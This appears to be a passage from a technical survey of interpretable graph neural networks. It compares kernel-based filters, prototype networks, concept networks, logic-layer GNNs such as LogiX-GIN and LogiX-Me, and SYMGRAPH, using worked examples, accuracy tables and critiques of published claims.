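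Labels make the comparison stricter, but only at the ends of each walk. RWGNN weights each pair of walks by how similar their first nodes are and how similar their last nodes are. Lee, Zhao and Akoglu (2024) point out in *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel* that RWGNN ignores the nodes in between. For two-step walks, a C–N–O chain scores 8 with itself and 6 with C–C–O, although the two chains have no two-step sequence of atoms in common. Their improved kernel, RWK+, compares the atoms at every step, which reduces the 6 to 0.

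Lee and colleagues tested the difference on graphs in which every edge joins nodes of different colours. When the training objective used only two-step walks, RWGNN never learned the target pattern, because nodes two steps apart always have the same colour. The network with RWK+ learned it every time. In a separate test, KerGNN predicted normalised counts of small structures. Switching to RWK+ and rescaling the score for each walk length reduced its average error for triangles from 0.117 to 0.080. The predicted counts were still approximate, even though a triangle fits easily into a filter.

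Kernel networks are also more similar to message-passing networks than they appear. The central step in computing RWK+ multiplies the node vectors by the graph's adjacency matrix and by a learned matrix, exactly as a GCN layer does before its non-linear function. RWK+ then applies an element-wise product to check the labels. Feng and colleagues likewise show that message-passing networks are special cases of KerGNN.

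### Soft edges and whole edges

The filters in RWGNN and KerGNN are continuous, with an adjustable weight for every possible edge and adjustable numbers for the node features. Gradient descent can train them directly, but someone who wants to draw a filter has to decide which weights count as edges. The drawing can also be misleading, because different filters can do the same thing. Lee and colleagues show that the $p$-step term of RWGNN's kernel equals

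$$\sum_{i,j} \big(X_G^\top A_G^{p} X_G\big)_{ij}\, \big(X_H^\top A_H^{p} X_H\big)_{ij}$$

where $X$ contains a graph's node features and $A$ is its adjacency matrix. The filter $H$ affects the result only through its weighted number of walks between each pair of features. Suppose all nodes have the same feature and walks have at most one step. A triangle whose edges all have a weight of 2/3 then has a weighted count of 4 one-step walks, just like a path with ordinary edges. The two filters would give the same response to every graph.

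Cosmo and colleagues use discrete filters instead. Each is an ordinary graph whose edges are either present or absent and whose nodes each have one label. Gradient descent cannot add a whole edge, so training proposes a random edit, such as adding an edge, removing one or changing a label. To estimate how an edit from $H$ to $H'$ would change the loss, it computes

$$\sum_v \frac{\partial\, \mathrm{loss}}{\partial x(v)} \big(K(H', G_v) - K(H, G_v)\big)$$

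where $x(v)$ is the filter's response at node $v$. The network accepts the edit if the result is zero or negative. It then keeps only the largest connected piece, so a filter can end up smaller than the maximum size.

This procedure works with any graph kernel because it doesn't need the kernel's gradient. For their main results, Cosmo and colleagues chose the Weisfeiler-Leman kernel, which counts pairs of nodes that have the same 1-WL colour. After two rounds, a triangle filter scores 27 with a triangle and 12 with a path, while a path filter scores 19 with a path and 12 with a triangle. Each filter here scores higher with its own shape, but its score with the other shape is still substantial. Inspecting a discrete filter therefore shows which graph the unit holds, but not which neighbourhoods activate it.

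### Matching nodes one to one

Many kernels compare every part of one graph with every part of the other, so a graph can score highly because of parts that do not correspond. GOMKCN, the network that Wang and colleagues proposed in April 2025, instead pairs each node of the neighbourhood with at most one node of the filter. It describes a node by a sequence of vectors. The first, $f_v^0$, contains the node's own features, and each later one sums the previous vectors of its neighbours. The similarity of nodes $u$ and $w$ is

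$$s(u,w) = \sum_{i=0}^{t} \exp\Big(-\frac{\lVert f_u^i - f_w^i \rVert^2}{d\,\tau}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\tau$ controls how strict the comparison is. The kernel adds up the similarities of the matched pairs.

Suppose every node has the feature 1 and the network sums over neighbours once. Each triangle node then has the sequence (1, 2), as does the middle node of the path, while the path's end nodes have (1, 1). With $\tau = 1$, the triangle scores 6 with itself and about 4.7 with the path. A stricter $\tau$ can lower the path's score almost to 4 but no further, because the nodes' own features still match. The path therefore still gets partial credit, but no other three-node graph can score higher than an exact match.

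Finding the best pairing is slow, so GOMKCN pairs each node in turn with the most similar partner still available. This can miss the best pairing, and the score may then depend on the order in which the nodes are listed.

GOMKCN still sums over neighbours, although Wang and colleagues criticise message passing for losing information in this way. They conclude from a test on random six-node graphs that their encoding is injective for unweighted graphs with features between 0 and 1, but the two triangles and the six-node ring are a counterexample. If every feature is 1, every node in both graphs has the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so a filter shaped like the ring gives the two triangles a perfect score.

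### Recovering planted motifs

To test whether training finds the right filters, Cosmo and colleagues built five datasets, each with 2,000 graphs and its own motif. They generated the graphs in pairs, with both graphs in a pair built from the same random base graph. They added the motif to one and a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges to the other, so a network could not tell the two apart by size alone.

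In each case, the filter with the strongest response looked very similar to the motif, apart from a few missing or misplaced edges in examples such as the ring and the wheel. The responses also clearly showed where the motif was in the graph. But the researchers compared the shapes by eye and did not report how often a filter matched the motif exactly. Partial credit may explain the wrong edges, since a nearly correct filter can be good enough for the classification.

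Wang and colleagues began with an easier task, in which they trained a single filter to copy a known six-node graph by maximising the similarity between the two. GOMKCN recovered both the edges and the features. With RWK+, the filter drifted towards a fully connected graph in which every feature was 1. Wang and colleagues suggest that walks going back and forth between the same nodes caused this. A simpler explanation is that all weights and features had to lie between 0 and 1, and raising any of them can only increase a count of weighted walks, so the score is highest when they all equal 1.

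They then planted ten copies of each of four six-node motifs in a graph of 1,000 nodes. Without using labels, they trained eight filters to increase the similarity between each neighbourhood and its closest filter. Four filters matched the motifs, three resembled patterns from the random base graph, and one looked like part of a motif. The filters had six nodes each, the same as the motifs, but an analyst working with real data would not know the motif size in advance.

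For classification, they generated 8,000 graphs, each with a 25-node base and one of four motifs that determined its label. A network with four filters classified every test graph correctly, and its filters closely resembled the motifs. But none of these graphs contained a random substitute like those in the tests by Cosmo and colleagues. The filters only had to tell four known motifs apart, so the perfect accuracy does not show that they would reject patterns that are similar to a motif but not the same.

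### Testing the explanations with AIM

A filter that resembles a motif may still have little influence on the network's decisions. AIM, the evaluation framework that Proszewska and Siddharth published in 2026, therefore tests the filters and the explanations of single predictions together. It has ten measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Level | Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
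| Accuracy | Instance-level accuracy | Do the highlighted nodes overlap with the reference explanation? |
| Accuracy | Model-level accuracy | How few edits separate each reference motif from the closest filter? |
| Instance | Sufficiency | Does the prediction stay the same in random subgraphs that contain the explanation? |
| Instance | Necessity | Does it change in random subgraphs that leave the explanation out? |
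| Instance | Robustness (nodes, edges) | Does the explanation survive small changes elsewhere that leave the prediction the same? |
| Instance | Consistency | Do repeated runs highlight the same nodes? |
| Model | Correctness (nodes, edges) | Does altering the filters change which nodes the explanation highlights? |
| Model | Redundancy | Do different filters respond to different graphs? |

Robustness and correctness each count as two measures, one for nodes and one for edges.

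Kernel networks do not highlight nodes by themselves, so Proszewska and Siddharth developed SHAPExplainer. It uses SHAP values to find how much each filter's total response contributed to the prediction, then divides that contribution among the nodes in proportion to the filter's response at each one. If a filter contributed 0.6 and its only responses were 3 at one node and 1 at another, the nodes get 0.45 and 0.15.

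With this division, the explanation also credits nodes whose neighbourhoods only partly match the filter. Suppose a graph contains one triangle and a separate ring of 12 nodes, and the prediction depends on the triangle filter from the table of walks. The ring then receives 69% of the credit. Each triangle node still gets more than each ring node, so a suitable threshold would recover the triangle.

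The next table gives the accuracy of the explanations. GKNN is the network by Cosmo and colleagues, and XGKN is a revised design described below. ProtGNN compares graphs with learned prototypes rather than with filters. Each cell lists instance-level accuracy, then model-level accuracy if the network has filters or prototypes.

| Network | BA-2Motifs | BAMultiShapes | MUTAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
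| GAT | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| ProtGNN | 0.33 / 0.76 | 0.22 / 0.80 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| GKNN | 0.49 / 0.80 | 0.17 / 0.83 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| KerGNN | 0.33 / 0.68 | 0.10 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| XGKN | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.31 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.81 |

GIN, an ordinary message-passing network, used with a post-hoc explainer, highlighted nodes about as accurately as GKNN and more accurately than KerGNN. Building filters into a network therefore did not by itself make the highlighted nodes more accurate.

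The other measures revealed more serious problems. Repeated runs often highlighted different nodes, especially on real data. Many filters responded to the same graphs, so they were largely redundant. Altering the filters or prototypes hardly changed the explanations, and Proszewska and Siddharth suspect that the networks do not use these learned concepts as intended.

For KerGNN, the random walk kernel may be another reason. If all nodes have the same features and all walks have the same length, changing a filter's edges multiplies its response at every node by the same factor, so each node's share of the credit doesn't depend on the filter's shape.

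XGKN changes KerGNN in several ways. Its kernel counts only walks that start at the central node of the neighbourhood, so that a response says more about that node. It also rescales the node features to make filters comparable. Instead of adding up the responses, it computes

$$\sum_v \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R \rVert} \log \frac{R_{vi}}{\lVert R \rVert}$$

for each filter $i$, where $R$ is the table of responses. Together with the rescaling, this is meant to encourage a more varied set of filters. The final classifier is as simple as possible, usually a single linear layer, so that the filters have a more direct effect on the prediction.

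Proszewska and Siddharth report that XGKN isolated the necessary parts of a graph better than earlier kernel networks did, and that its explanations agreed more closely with its filters. Its accuracy was similar to that of the other networks, at 84.2% on MUTAG compared with 81.9% for KerGNN and 81.5% for GIN. But XGKN still counts walks, so with walks of up to two steps, a triangle filter gives a score of 63 to a node in a triangle and 39 to the middle node of a path.

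XGKN's lead in explanation accuracy also depends on the threshold for highlighting nodes, which the researchers chose to fit the reference explanations. On BAMultiShapes, moving the threshold by 0.1 in either direction lowered XGKN's score from 0.31 to 0.22 or 0.20, about the level GIN reached with its own best threshold. The choice of explainer mattered even more. On BA-2Motifs, XGKN scored 0.50 with SHAPExplainer but only 0.10 with Integrated Gradients, the explainer used for GIN. Low explanation accuracy can therefore come from the explainer, even if the filters are good.

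### Prototypes made of vectors

Prototype networks resemble these methods but compare vectors instead of graphs. *ProtGNN* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard message-passing network to turn a graph into a vector, then measures how close that vector is to several learned prototype vectors. The prediction depends on these similarities. To show users what a prototype means, the method represents it by a graph with a similar vector.

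Prototype networks therefore have all the mixing that message passing causes. A ProtGNN gives the two triangles and the six-node ring the same similarity to every prototype, whichever of the two graphs it uses to illustrate the prototype. A kernel network may also match both graphs to a filter, but the filter is at least part of the computation, whereas a prototype's drawing is an interpretation that someone adds afterwards.

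In the AIM tests, ProtGNN had the highest accuracy on MUTAG, at 89.4%, but the atoms it highlighted agreed least with the reference explanation, which is uncertain for that dataset. ProtGNN did better than the kernel networks on sufficiency and necessity, but its explanations were less robust, probably because it samples subgraphs at random.

### Cost, accuracy and filter size

The networks with discrete filters are the slowest. On one processor core, training GKNN took Cosmo and colleagues an average of 1.4 hours for MUTAG and 21 hours for NCI1, which has 4,110 molecules. Accuracy was also lower when there were many node labels, because the search had more edits to try. On NCI1, which has 37 labels, GKNN reached 71.5%, compared with 78.6% for GIN. In *MoSE*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of GKNN on nine node-classification datasets. One version ran out of time or memory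 on all nine, and the other on six.

Accuracy comparisons vary too much between studies to show which method is best. On MUTAG, GKNN scored 85.7% against GIN's 78.1% in tests by Cosmo and colleagues, but 75.7% against GIN's 81.5% in tests by Proszewska and Siddharth. Wang and colleagues report a larger lead for GOMKCN on ENZYMES, a set of proteins in six classes, with 67.0% against GIN's 52.2%. But they left GAT out of that comparison, and it reached 62.5% in tests by Ye and colleagues.

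Explicit filters did not always help on structural tasks either. On a synthetic dataset whose two classes are graphs with cycles and graphs without them, Ye and colleagues measured 80.5% for RWGNN and 79.3% for KerGNN, slightly below the 81.2% of an ordinary GCN.

The designer also has to choose the filter size before training. Cosmo and colleagues, like Proszewska and Siddharth, used at most six or eight nodes because the number of possible graphs grows exponentially with size. A nitro group attached to a benzene ring has nine non-hydrogen atoms, so an eight-node filter cannot hold this combination, which Xiong and colleagues identified as a strong sign of mutagenicity. The network would have to represent it with several overlapping filters, which the perceptron would then combine.

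Filters that are too large cause a different problem. On two synthetic datasets, Ye and colleagues found that RWGNN's six-node filters contained isolated nodes that contributed little to the pattern. Their network, MoSE, has groups of filters of different sizes and learns which groups to use for each node. Its filters had fewer unnecessary nodes, and it was more accurate than RWGNN and KerGNN on all eight real graph classification datasets. However, MoSE still uses a random walk kernel, so choosing a better size does not stop a filter from responding to the wrong shape.

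## Keeping message passing but forcing discrete states

A kernel filter's response varies continuously, so the wrong shape can still produce a partial response. Another group of designs keeps message passing but pushes the values inside the network towards 0 or 1. If each neighbour contributes 1 when it has a certain property and 0 when it doesn't, the sum is the number of neighbours with that property.

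### Assigning nodes to concepts

*Interpretable Graph Networks Formulate Universal Algebra Conjectures* (Giannini, Fioravanti et al., 2023) uses a simple version of this idea to study lattices, which are ordered sets where every two elements have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound. An ordinary message-passing layer first gives each node a vector. The network then replaces the largest coordinate with 1 and the others with 0, so (0.2, −0.4, 0.3) becomes (0, 0, 1). Each position stands for a concept, so adding up the nodes' vectors shows how often each concept occurs.

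A lattice is distributive only if it contains neither of two particular five-element lattices. One is a ring of five nodes, each with two neighbours, so its total is (0, 0, 5). In the other, a top and a bottom node are each joined to three middle nodes, so its total is (2, 0, 3). A linear classifier predicts the label from these totals.

The counts are exact, but a concept can still include very different vectors. For example, (0.2, −0.4, 0.3) and (8, −5, 9) are far apart but belong to the same concept because the third coordinate is the largest in both. Giannini and colleagues illustrate each concept with examples from the training data and treat nodes with the same concept as having similar neighbourhoods, but the rounding step doesn't guarantee that similarity.

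*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) forms concepts for parts of a graph as well as for nodes. The network softly assigns each node to a fixed number of clusters, then processes the graph again for each cluster, weighting edges by how strongly the nodes they connect belong to it. It pools each cluster into a concept and gives it an importance score between 0 and 1. The prediction depends on these scores.

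On a dataset where the positive graphs contain a grid or a house but not both, this network reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for a version that averages over all nodes. But a user who saw only the subgraph concepts would miss most of what determined the label of molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset. A decision tree trained to predict the label from these concepts alone was right 56.6% of the time. Adding the importance scores raised this to 76.7%, close to the network's own 80.5%.

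The clusters do not always separate the motifs either. In one example with a grid and a house, the network put both in the same cluster, which scored 0.76, while the background clusters scored between 0.55 and 0.74. Magister and colleagues note that the number of clusters may have been too low.

### Reading a rule from the weights

LogiX-GIN, which *On Logic-based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* introduced, goes further by making the states in every layer nearly discrete and restricting how the network can combine them. This allows each layer to be translated into a rule. The translation relies on a logic layer that Ragno, Plantevit and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Explainable Logic Layers*, had developed for other kinds of data. It computes

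$$y = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big), \qquad w_i \geq 0$$

where each input $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and $\sigma$ is a steep sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The output counts as true if it exceeds 0.5. This happens exactly when the weights of the active inputs add up to more than $-b$.

An example in AIhub's *TELL* (2025) has weights of 5, 2 and 2 and $b = -2.5$. The first input is enough alone, since 5 is more than 2.5. The second and third are enough only together. The rule is therefore "$x_1$, or both $x_2$ and $x_3$".

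Because no weight is negative, activating another input cannot make a true output false. The search for rules can therefore stop once a set of inputs is large enough to make the output true. The network also receives $1 - x$ as an input so that it can express "not carbon".

A rule can be exact and still describe a fuzzy pattern. If twenty inputs have a weight of 1 and $b = -9.5$, any ten of them activate the output. The full rule lists 184,756 combinations, although it is equivalent to "at least ten of the twenty". Ragno and colleagues acknowledge that extraction takes exponential time in the worst case, and they remove small weights during training to keep the rules short.

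### One atom in one layer

The nitrogen in nitrobenzene has one carbon and two oxygen neighbours. A LogiX-GIN layer first adds up their one-hot vectors, giving counts of 1 for carbon, 0 for nitrogen and 2 for oxygen.

The logic layer needs inputs of 0 or 1, so the network next has to turn each count into a yes-or-no condition. It uses the Fourier step function, which adds several sine waves to approximate a square wave:

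$$\beta(a) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{S(wa + c)}{2\,S(\pi/2)}\right), \qquad S(\theta) = \sum_{i=0}^{T} \frac{\sin((2i+1)\theta)}{2i+1}$$

Here $a$ is the count, and clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. The learned parameters $w$ and $c$ determine the interval of counts that gives a 1. A larger $T$ makes the edges of the interval steeper.

Suppose the interval for oxygen runs from 1.2 to 2.8, which corresponds to $w = \pi/1.6$ and $c = -1.2\pi/1.6$. The table shows the results with one sine wave ($T = 0$) and with two ($T = 1$).

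| Oxygen neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sine wave | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Two sine waves | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With two waves, the function detects exactly two oxygens among atoms with up to four neighbours. But it is also active at five, because a sine wave repeats. An interval of width 1.6 recurs every 3.2, so the one from 1.2 to 2.8 recurs from 4.4 to 6.0. Atoms rarely have that many neighbours, but a user in a Reddit thread can have hundreds, and a rule that lists only the first interval would be wrong there.

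For carbon, suppose the interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5, which means "at least one" for atoms with up to four neighbours. The nitro nitrogen meets both conditions, so the logic layer receives two ones. If both weights are 3 and $b = -5$, the sum inside the sigmoid is 1 and the output is true. If only one condition held, the sum would be −2 and the output would be false. The resulting rule is "at least one carbon neighbour and exactly two oxygen neighbours".

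In the next layer, the ring carbon attached to this nitrogen adds up its neighbours' outputs. The nitrogen contributes 1 and the two neighbouring ring carbons contribute 0, so the sum is the number of neighbours that satisfy the rule.

Converting each count separately also solves the problem with the carbamate neuron. A logic layer can require exactly one nitrogen and exactly two oxygens, which excludes carbonates and ureas.

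The example rule still matches the carbon of a carboxylic acid, which also has one carbon and two oxygen neighbours. Excluding that carbon requires knowing the central atom's own element. In Palumbo and colleagues' equations for LogiX-GIN, a node's new state depends only on its neighbours. But a rule they print for the trained network also checks a nitrogen's own element, so the network must have had this information in some form.

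### Adding bond types before the sum

LogiX-GIN's states describe atoms, not bonds. Counting bond types as well would not be enough, because the sums do not show which bond leads to which neighbour. In a nitro group, the nitrogen is usually drawn with a double bond to one oxygen and single bonds to the other oxygen and the carbon. In the related aci-nitro form, the double bond goes to the carbon. In both forms, the nitrogen has one carbon neighbour, two oxygen neighbours, one double bond and two single bonds, so the counts are identical.

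LogiX-Me, which Palumbo and colleagues presented in 2026, solves this by applying a logic layer to each edge before summing:

$$m_{vu} = \sigma\big(W\,[h_v,\ h_u,\ e_{vu}] + b\big)$$

Here $h_v$ and $h_u$ are the states of the two atoms, $e_{vu}$ contains the bond type, and no weight in $W$ is negative. One coordinate of the message might represent "$u$ is an oxygen and the bond is double", with weights of 3 for each condition and $b = -5$. Its sum over the neighbours is 1 for the nitro nitrogen and 0 for the aci-nitro nitrogen. The Fourier step function and a second logic layer then turn the counts into the atom's new state.

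A setting controls whether bond types enter every layer or only the first. Palumbo and colleagues argue that the first layer could learn any bond property that a later layer might need, but this is not true in general. A counterexample is a pair of molecules, each a ring of eight carbons with alternating single and double bonds and methyl groups on two adjacent carbons. Those two carbons are joined by a double bond in one molecule and a single bond in the other.

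In both versions, every ring carbon has one double and one single bond within the ring, so the first layer gives matching atoms the same states. Without bond types, later layers cannot distinguish the two versions, no matter how many are added. If the second layer also receives bond types, it can detect a double bond between two carbons that each have a methyl group.

### Accuracy against the teacher

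Both networks are difficult to train from scratch. An ordinary sigmoid has a slope of at most 1/4, and five layers of LogiX-Me contain ten sigmoids in succession. If the weights are close to 1, the gradient can shrink to less than a millionth of its original size by the time it reaches the first layer.

Palumbo and colleagues therefore first train an unconstrained teacher network with the same overall design. It uses ordinary perceptrons, with activations that encourage nearly binary values. LogiX-Me then learns to reproduce the teacher's messages and node states layer by layer (distillation) before training on the labels. The number of sine waves increases during this second phase. A final phase pushes small weights towards zero to shorten the rules.

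The table shows mean accuracy in per cent over five random seeds, with the reported spread. The task in BACommunity, a synthetic dataset, is to classify nodes by their community and their role in a house motif. The other datasets involve classifying whole graphs.

| Dataset | Teacher | LogiX-GIN | LogiX-Me |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 71.6 ± 8.0 | 81.1 ± 4.7 | 85.3 ± 4.4 |
| Mutagenicity | 82.5 ± 2.0 | 79.3 ± 1.3 | 78.6 ± 3.0 |
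| NCI1 | 80.2 ± 1.7 | 78.4 ± 1.3 | 77.6 ± 1.7 |
| BBBP | 85.2 ± 1.8 | 86.4 ± 0.9 | 86.4 ± 2.0 |
| PROTEINS | 72.9 ± 6.8 | 70.9 ± 5.6 | 75.2 ± 6.2 |
| Reddit-Binary | 94.6 ± 1.2 | 85.6 ± 3.2 | 87.8 ± 3.3 |
| BACommunity | 95.9 ± 1.4 | 85.7 ± 2.7 | 94.3 ± 1.0 |

Forcing states towards 0 or 1 caused little loss of accuracy on most datasets. LogiX-Me scored 6.8 points below the teacher on Reddit-Binary, the largest loss, and 3.9 points below on Mutagenicity. Its large lead over the teacher on MUTAG is mostly due to the teacher's low accuracy of 71.6%, which is well below what ordinary networks usually reach on that dataset.

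Palumbo and colleagues attribute LogiX-Me's gains over LogiX-GIN to its conditions on edges. But LogiX-Me showed no clear gain on the molecular datasets, where bond types should help most. The clearest improvement, on BACommunity, cannot come from bond types, because that dataset has no edge features.

Palumbo and colleagues say that LogiX-GIN's logic cannot express the patterns behind the BACommunity gain. Without edge features, however, LogiX-Me's logic is no more expressive than graded modal logic. A condition on an edge then involves only the states of its two ends, and all of a node's edges share one end, the node itself. "At least two edges lead from a carbon to a nitrogen" therefore means the same as "this node is a carbon, and at least two of its neighbours are nitrogens". LogiX-Me may have done better because it was easier to train or because each message includes the node's own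 state. Separating these effects would require training LogiX-Me on the molecules without bond types, which Palumbo and colleagues do not report doing.

### What the nitro-group rule matches

As evidence of LogiX-Me's precision, Palumbo and colleagues print a rule that it learned on MUTAG:

$$\begin{aligned}&\exists^{\geq 1} y\,\big(E(x,y) \wedge \mathrm{C}(x) \wedge \mathrm{N}(y) \wedge \mathrm{single}(e_{xy})\big)\\ &\wedge\ \exists^{\geq 1} z\,\big(E(y,z) \wedge \mathrm{N}(y) \wedge \mathrm{O}(z) \wedge \mathrm{double}(e_{yz})\big)\end{aligned}$$

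The first line describes a carbon $x$ with a single bond to a nitrogen $y$. The second describes a nitrogen $y$ with a double bond to an oxygen $z$. But the brackets that define $y$ close at the end of the first line, so $y$ is undefined in the second. As printed, the rule does not require both bonds to involve the same nitrogen.

The intended meaning is probably that they do, and LogiX-Me can express this with two layers. The first marks every nitrogen that has a double bond to an oxygen, and the second detects a carbon with a single bond to a marked nitrogen. Both layers therefore need bond types.

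Even with this correction, the rule requires only one oxygen, while a nitro group has two. LogiX-GIN's rule requires at least two oxygens on the nitrogen but ignores bond types. The table shows the results of applying LogiX-GIN's rule and both readings of LogiX-Me's rule to four molecules.

| Molecule | LogiX-GIN | LogiX-Me, same nitrogen | LogiX-Me, any two nitrogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrobenzene | Yes | Yes | Yes |
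| Aci-nitro form of nitroethane | Yes | No | No |
| Nitrosobenzene (C–N=O) | No | Yes | Yes |
| N-nitrosodimethylamine (C–N–N=O) | No | No | Yes |

Only nitrobenzene contains a nitro group, and every version also accepts at least one of the other molecules. Palumbo and colleagues say LogiX-Me can distinguish nitro groups from generic C–N–O chains, but the printed rule doesn't support this. Nitrosobenzene contains such a chain without a nitro group and still satisfies the rule.

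The design can express the complete pattern, because the first logic layer could count oxygens with double bonds and oxygens with single bonds separately, and the second could require one of each. But if the shorter pattern separated the molecules equally well, nothing in training favored the complete one. A rule is still more useful here than a highlighted nitro group, because a chemist can see from it that the second oxygen is missing.

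### Rings and other missing patterns

Like other message-passing networks, LogiX-GIN and LogiX-Me cannot recognise rings in general, because no layer can determine whether two paths end at the same atom. Bond types do not help distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl, since all bonds in both molecules are single.

Even so, both networks classify every test graph correctly on BA-2Motifs and BAMultiShapes. Their rules must therefore describe something that accompanies the houses, cycles, grids and wheels, such as neighbour counts. An explanation that highlighted a cycle would suggest that the network had recognised the cycle, but the rule would show the feature the network used instead.

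Chemical data can contain information about rings before training starts. If chemistry software labels a bond as aromatic, LogiX-Me can use that label in a rule to identify atoms in aromatic rings, but the software, not the network, has detected the ring. *Optimal Transport Prototypes and Symbolic Logic Combination for Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Vincent, Perez and colleagues, 2026) combines symbolic logic with prototypes, so rules can refer to learned patterns instead of neighbour counts alone.

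Discrete conditions, like graded modal logic, cannot compare counts that have no upper limit, such as whether a node has more nitrogen than oxygen neighbours. *A Modal Logic for Explaining some Graph Neural Networks* (2023) therefore defines a larger logic that combines counting with linear inequalities. LogiX-GIN keeps the simpler logic and restricts the network to fit it.

### When nearly binary is not enough

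The exact translation from weights to rules assumes that every input is 0 or 1. In a trained network, a sigmoid produces values between 0 and 1, and the next layer adds these without rounding. The nitro neuron above, with its internal sum of 1, outputs 0.73 if the sigmoid is not steep. An atom with two such neighbours then receives 1.46. If the next condition requires at least 1.5, it is false in the network but true under the rule, where the two neighbours add up to 2.

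Small values can also add up to a false count. The sigmoid turns an internal sum of −2 into 0.12, so five inactive neighbours contribute 0.6, enough to satisfy a condition that starts at 0.5. Making the sigmoid four times steeper reduces each contribution to about 0.0003, so the same error would take roughly 1,500 inactive neighbours. Atoms have far fewer neighbours than that, but the busiest users in very large discussion threads could have enough.

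Ragno and colleagues tested a logic layer on data other than graphs and measured how well the rules extracted from it matched the network's predictions. In one test, the correct rule used thresholds of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.7 on three real-valued inputs, and the best run recovered 0.48, 0.20 and 0.70. The average F1 score for agreement between the rules and the network was 97.8% in this test and 95.2% on a harder task with bird photographs.

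Part of the disagreement comes from choosing between classes. Each class has its own output and rule, and the network picks the class with the highest output. If two outputs are 0.9 and 0.7, both rules are satisfied, but the network picks only the first class. When Ragno and colleagues tested each output separately on four datasets, the rules matched the outputs perfectly. But those tests did not involve several rounds of summing over neighbours, where errors can accumulate.

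LogiX-Me also combines the node states of each layer by sum, mean and maximum before its final logic layer. A sum or a mean is usually not 0 or 1, so the exact translation does not cover this step without an additional threshold. Palumbo and colleagues report the network's accuracy but not how often the extracted rules give the same prediction as the network.

The rules describe LogiX-Me, the distilled network that makes the final predictions, and not its teacher. On MUTAG, the two networks' average accuracies differ by 13.7 points. If both were tested on the same molecules, they must disagree on at least 13.7% of them. Someone who wants to explain an existing network cannot use LogiX-Me's rules to do so.

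The teacher can still influence the form of the rules, because LogiX-Me learns to match the teacher's individual messages and node states. If one of the teacher's neurons responds to a varied mixture of neighbourhoods, the corresponding rule may need many alternatives. Rules also grow when a user traces them back to the input. If every condition depends on three conditions in the layer below, a fifth-layer rule expands to 243 conditions on the original atoms and bonds. Ragno's *On Logic-Based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* also lists distillation's long training time as a limitation of LogiX-GIN.

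Rounding every state to 0 or 1 when the network makes a prediction would remove the mismatch within the layers. It could also change some predictions, so researchers would have to measure the accuracy of the rounded network separately.

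## Replacing learned aggregation with explicit subgraph descriptions

LogiX-GIN and LogiX-Me make the values inside a network nearly discrete, but they still add up messages from neighbours. SYMGRAPH, which Geng and colleagues presented in February 2026, has neither messages nor neurons. It takes the subgraph around each atom, identifies its shape, records which elements occupy each position, and classifies the molecule by counting the results.

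### One molecule, step by step

Propanamide is a chain of three carbons whose last carbon is also bonded to an oxygen and a nitrogen. Without hydrogens, it has five atoms and four bonds. SYMGRAPH extracts the subgraph within two bonds of each atom and computes its hash, a code that depends on the subgraph's shape but not on its elements.

| Central atom | Atoms within two bonds | Shape |
|---|---|---|
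| First carbon | Three carbons | Chain of three |
| Middle carbon | All five atoms | Fork (a chain of three with two tips on its last atom) |
| Last carbon | All five atoms | Fork |
| Oxygen | O, N and two carbons | Three-armed star |
| Nitrogen | O, N and two carbons | Three-armed star |

SYMGRAPH then groups the positions in each shape into orbits. Two positions share an orbit if some symmetry of the shape exchanges them. The two tips of the fork can swap places without changing any bonds, so they form one orbit, and each of the other three positions forms its own. For the fork in propanamide, SYMGRAPH records a carbon in each of the three single positions, and one oxygen and one nitrogen at the tips. It groups bonds in the same way.

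Each shape has its own small decision tree. The tree for forks might test whether the tips include an oxygen, then whether they include a nitrogen. A fork that passes both tests ends at a particular leaf, and the shape and leaf together form a predicate. The middle and last carbons have the same subgraph, so they satisfy the same predicate.

Counting the predicates over the whole molecule gives two forks, two stars and one chain, written (2, 2, 1). A second decision tree classifies the molecule from these counts, using tests such as "at least two forks". A random forest, which combines many trees, can replace this tree.

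In 3-aminopropan-1-ol, the chain of three carbons has the nitrogen at one end and the oxygen at the other. If a network simply adds up neighbours' vectors twice, the middle carbon receives the same total as in propanamide. SYMGRAPH distinguishes the two molecules because the subgraph around the middle carbon in 3-aminopropan-1-ol is a chain of five atoms, which has a different hash from the corresponding subgraph in propanamide.

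SYMGRAPH uses an evolutionary search to choose how finely each local tree divides its shape. The search tries 1 to 16 leaves per shape, rewards accuracy and penalises the total number of leaves. It runs for five generations with 100 candidates each. SYMGRAPH grows every local tree to full size once and stores which leaf each atom reaches at every smaller size, so it can test new candidates without retraining those trees.

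### What the hash and the orbits add

Geng and colleagues prove that SYMGRAPH's predicates separate cases that the 1-WL test cannot, such as the two triangles and the six-node ring. But the hash is itself a Weisfeiler-Leman hash, so it would give both graphs the same code if it were applied to each whole graph.

Kernel networks gain their advantage by applying colour refinement to small pieces of the graph. Each node in the ring forms a chain with its two neighbours, and colour refinement immediately separates this chain from the triangle because the chain has ends and the triangle does not. An ordinary message-passing network would gain the same advantage if it ran separately on each piece.

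The proof assumes that different subgraphs always get different hashes, which a Weisfeiler-Leman hash does not guarantee. Suppose we add a hub to each graph and join it to all six existing nodes. In both graphs, the hub has six neighbours and every other node has three. The entire graph lies within two steps of any node, so with a radius of two steps, all nodes in both graphs get the same hash. If their features are also identical, SYMGRAPH cannot tell the graphs apart. With a radius of one step it can, because the subgraph around an outer node has six edges in one graph and five in the other. A larger radius can therefore make SYMGRAPH worse at distinguishing graphs.

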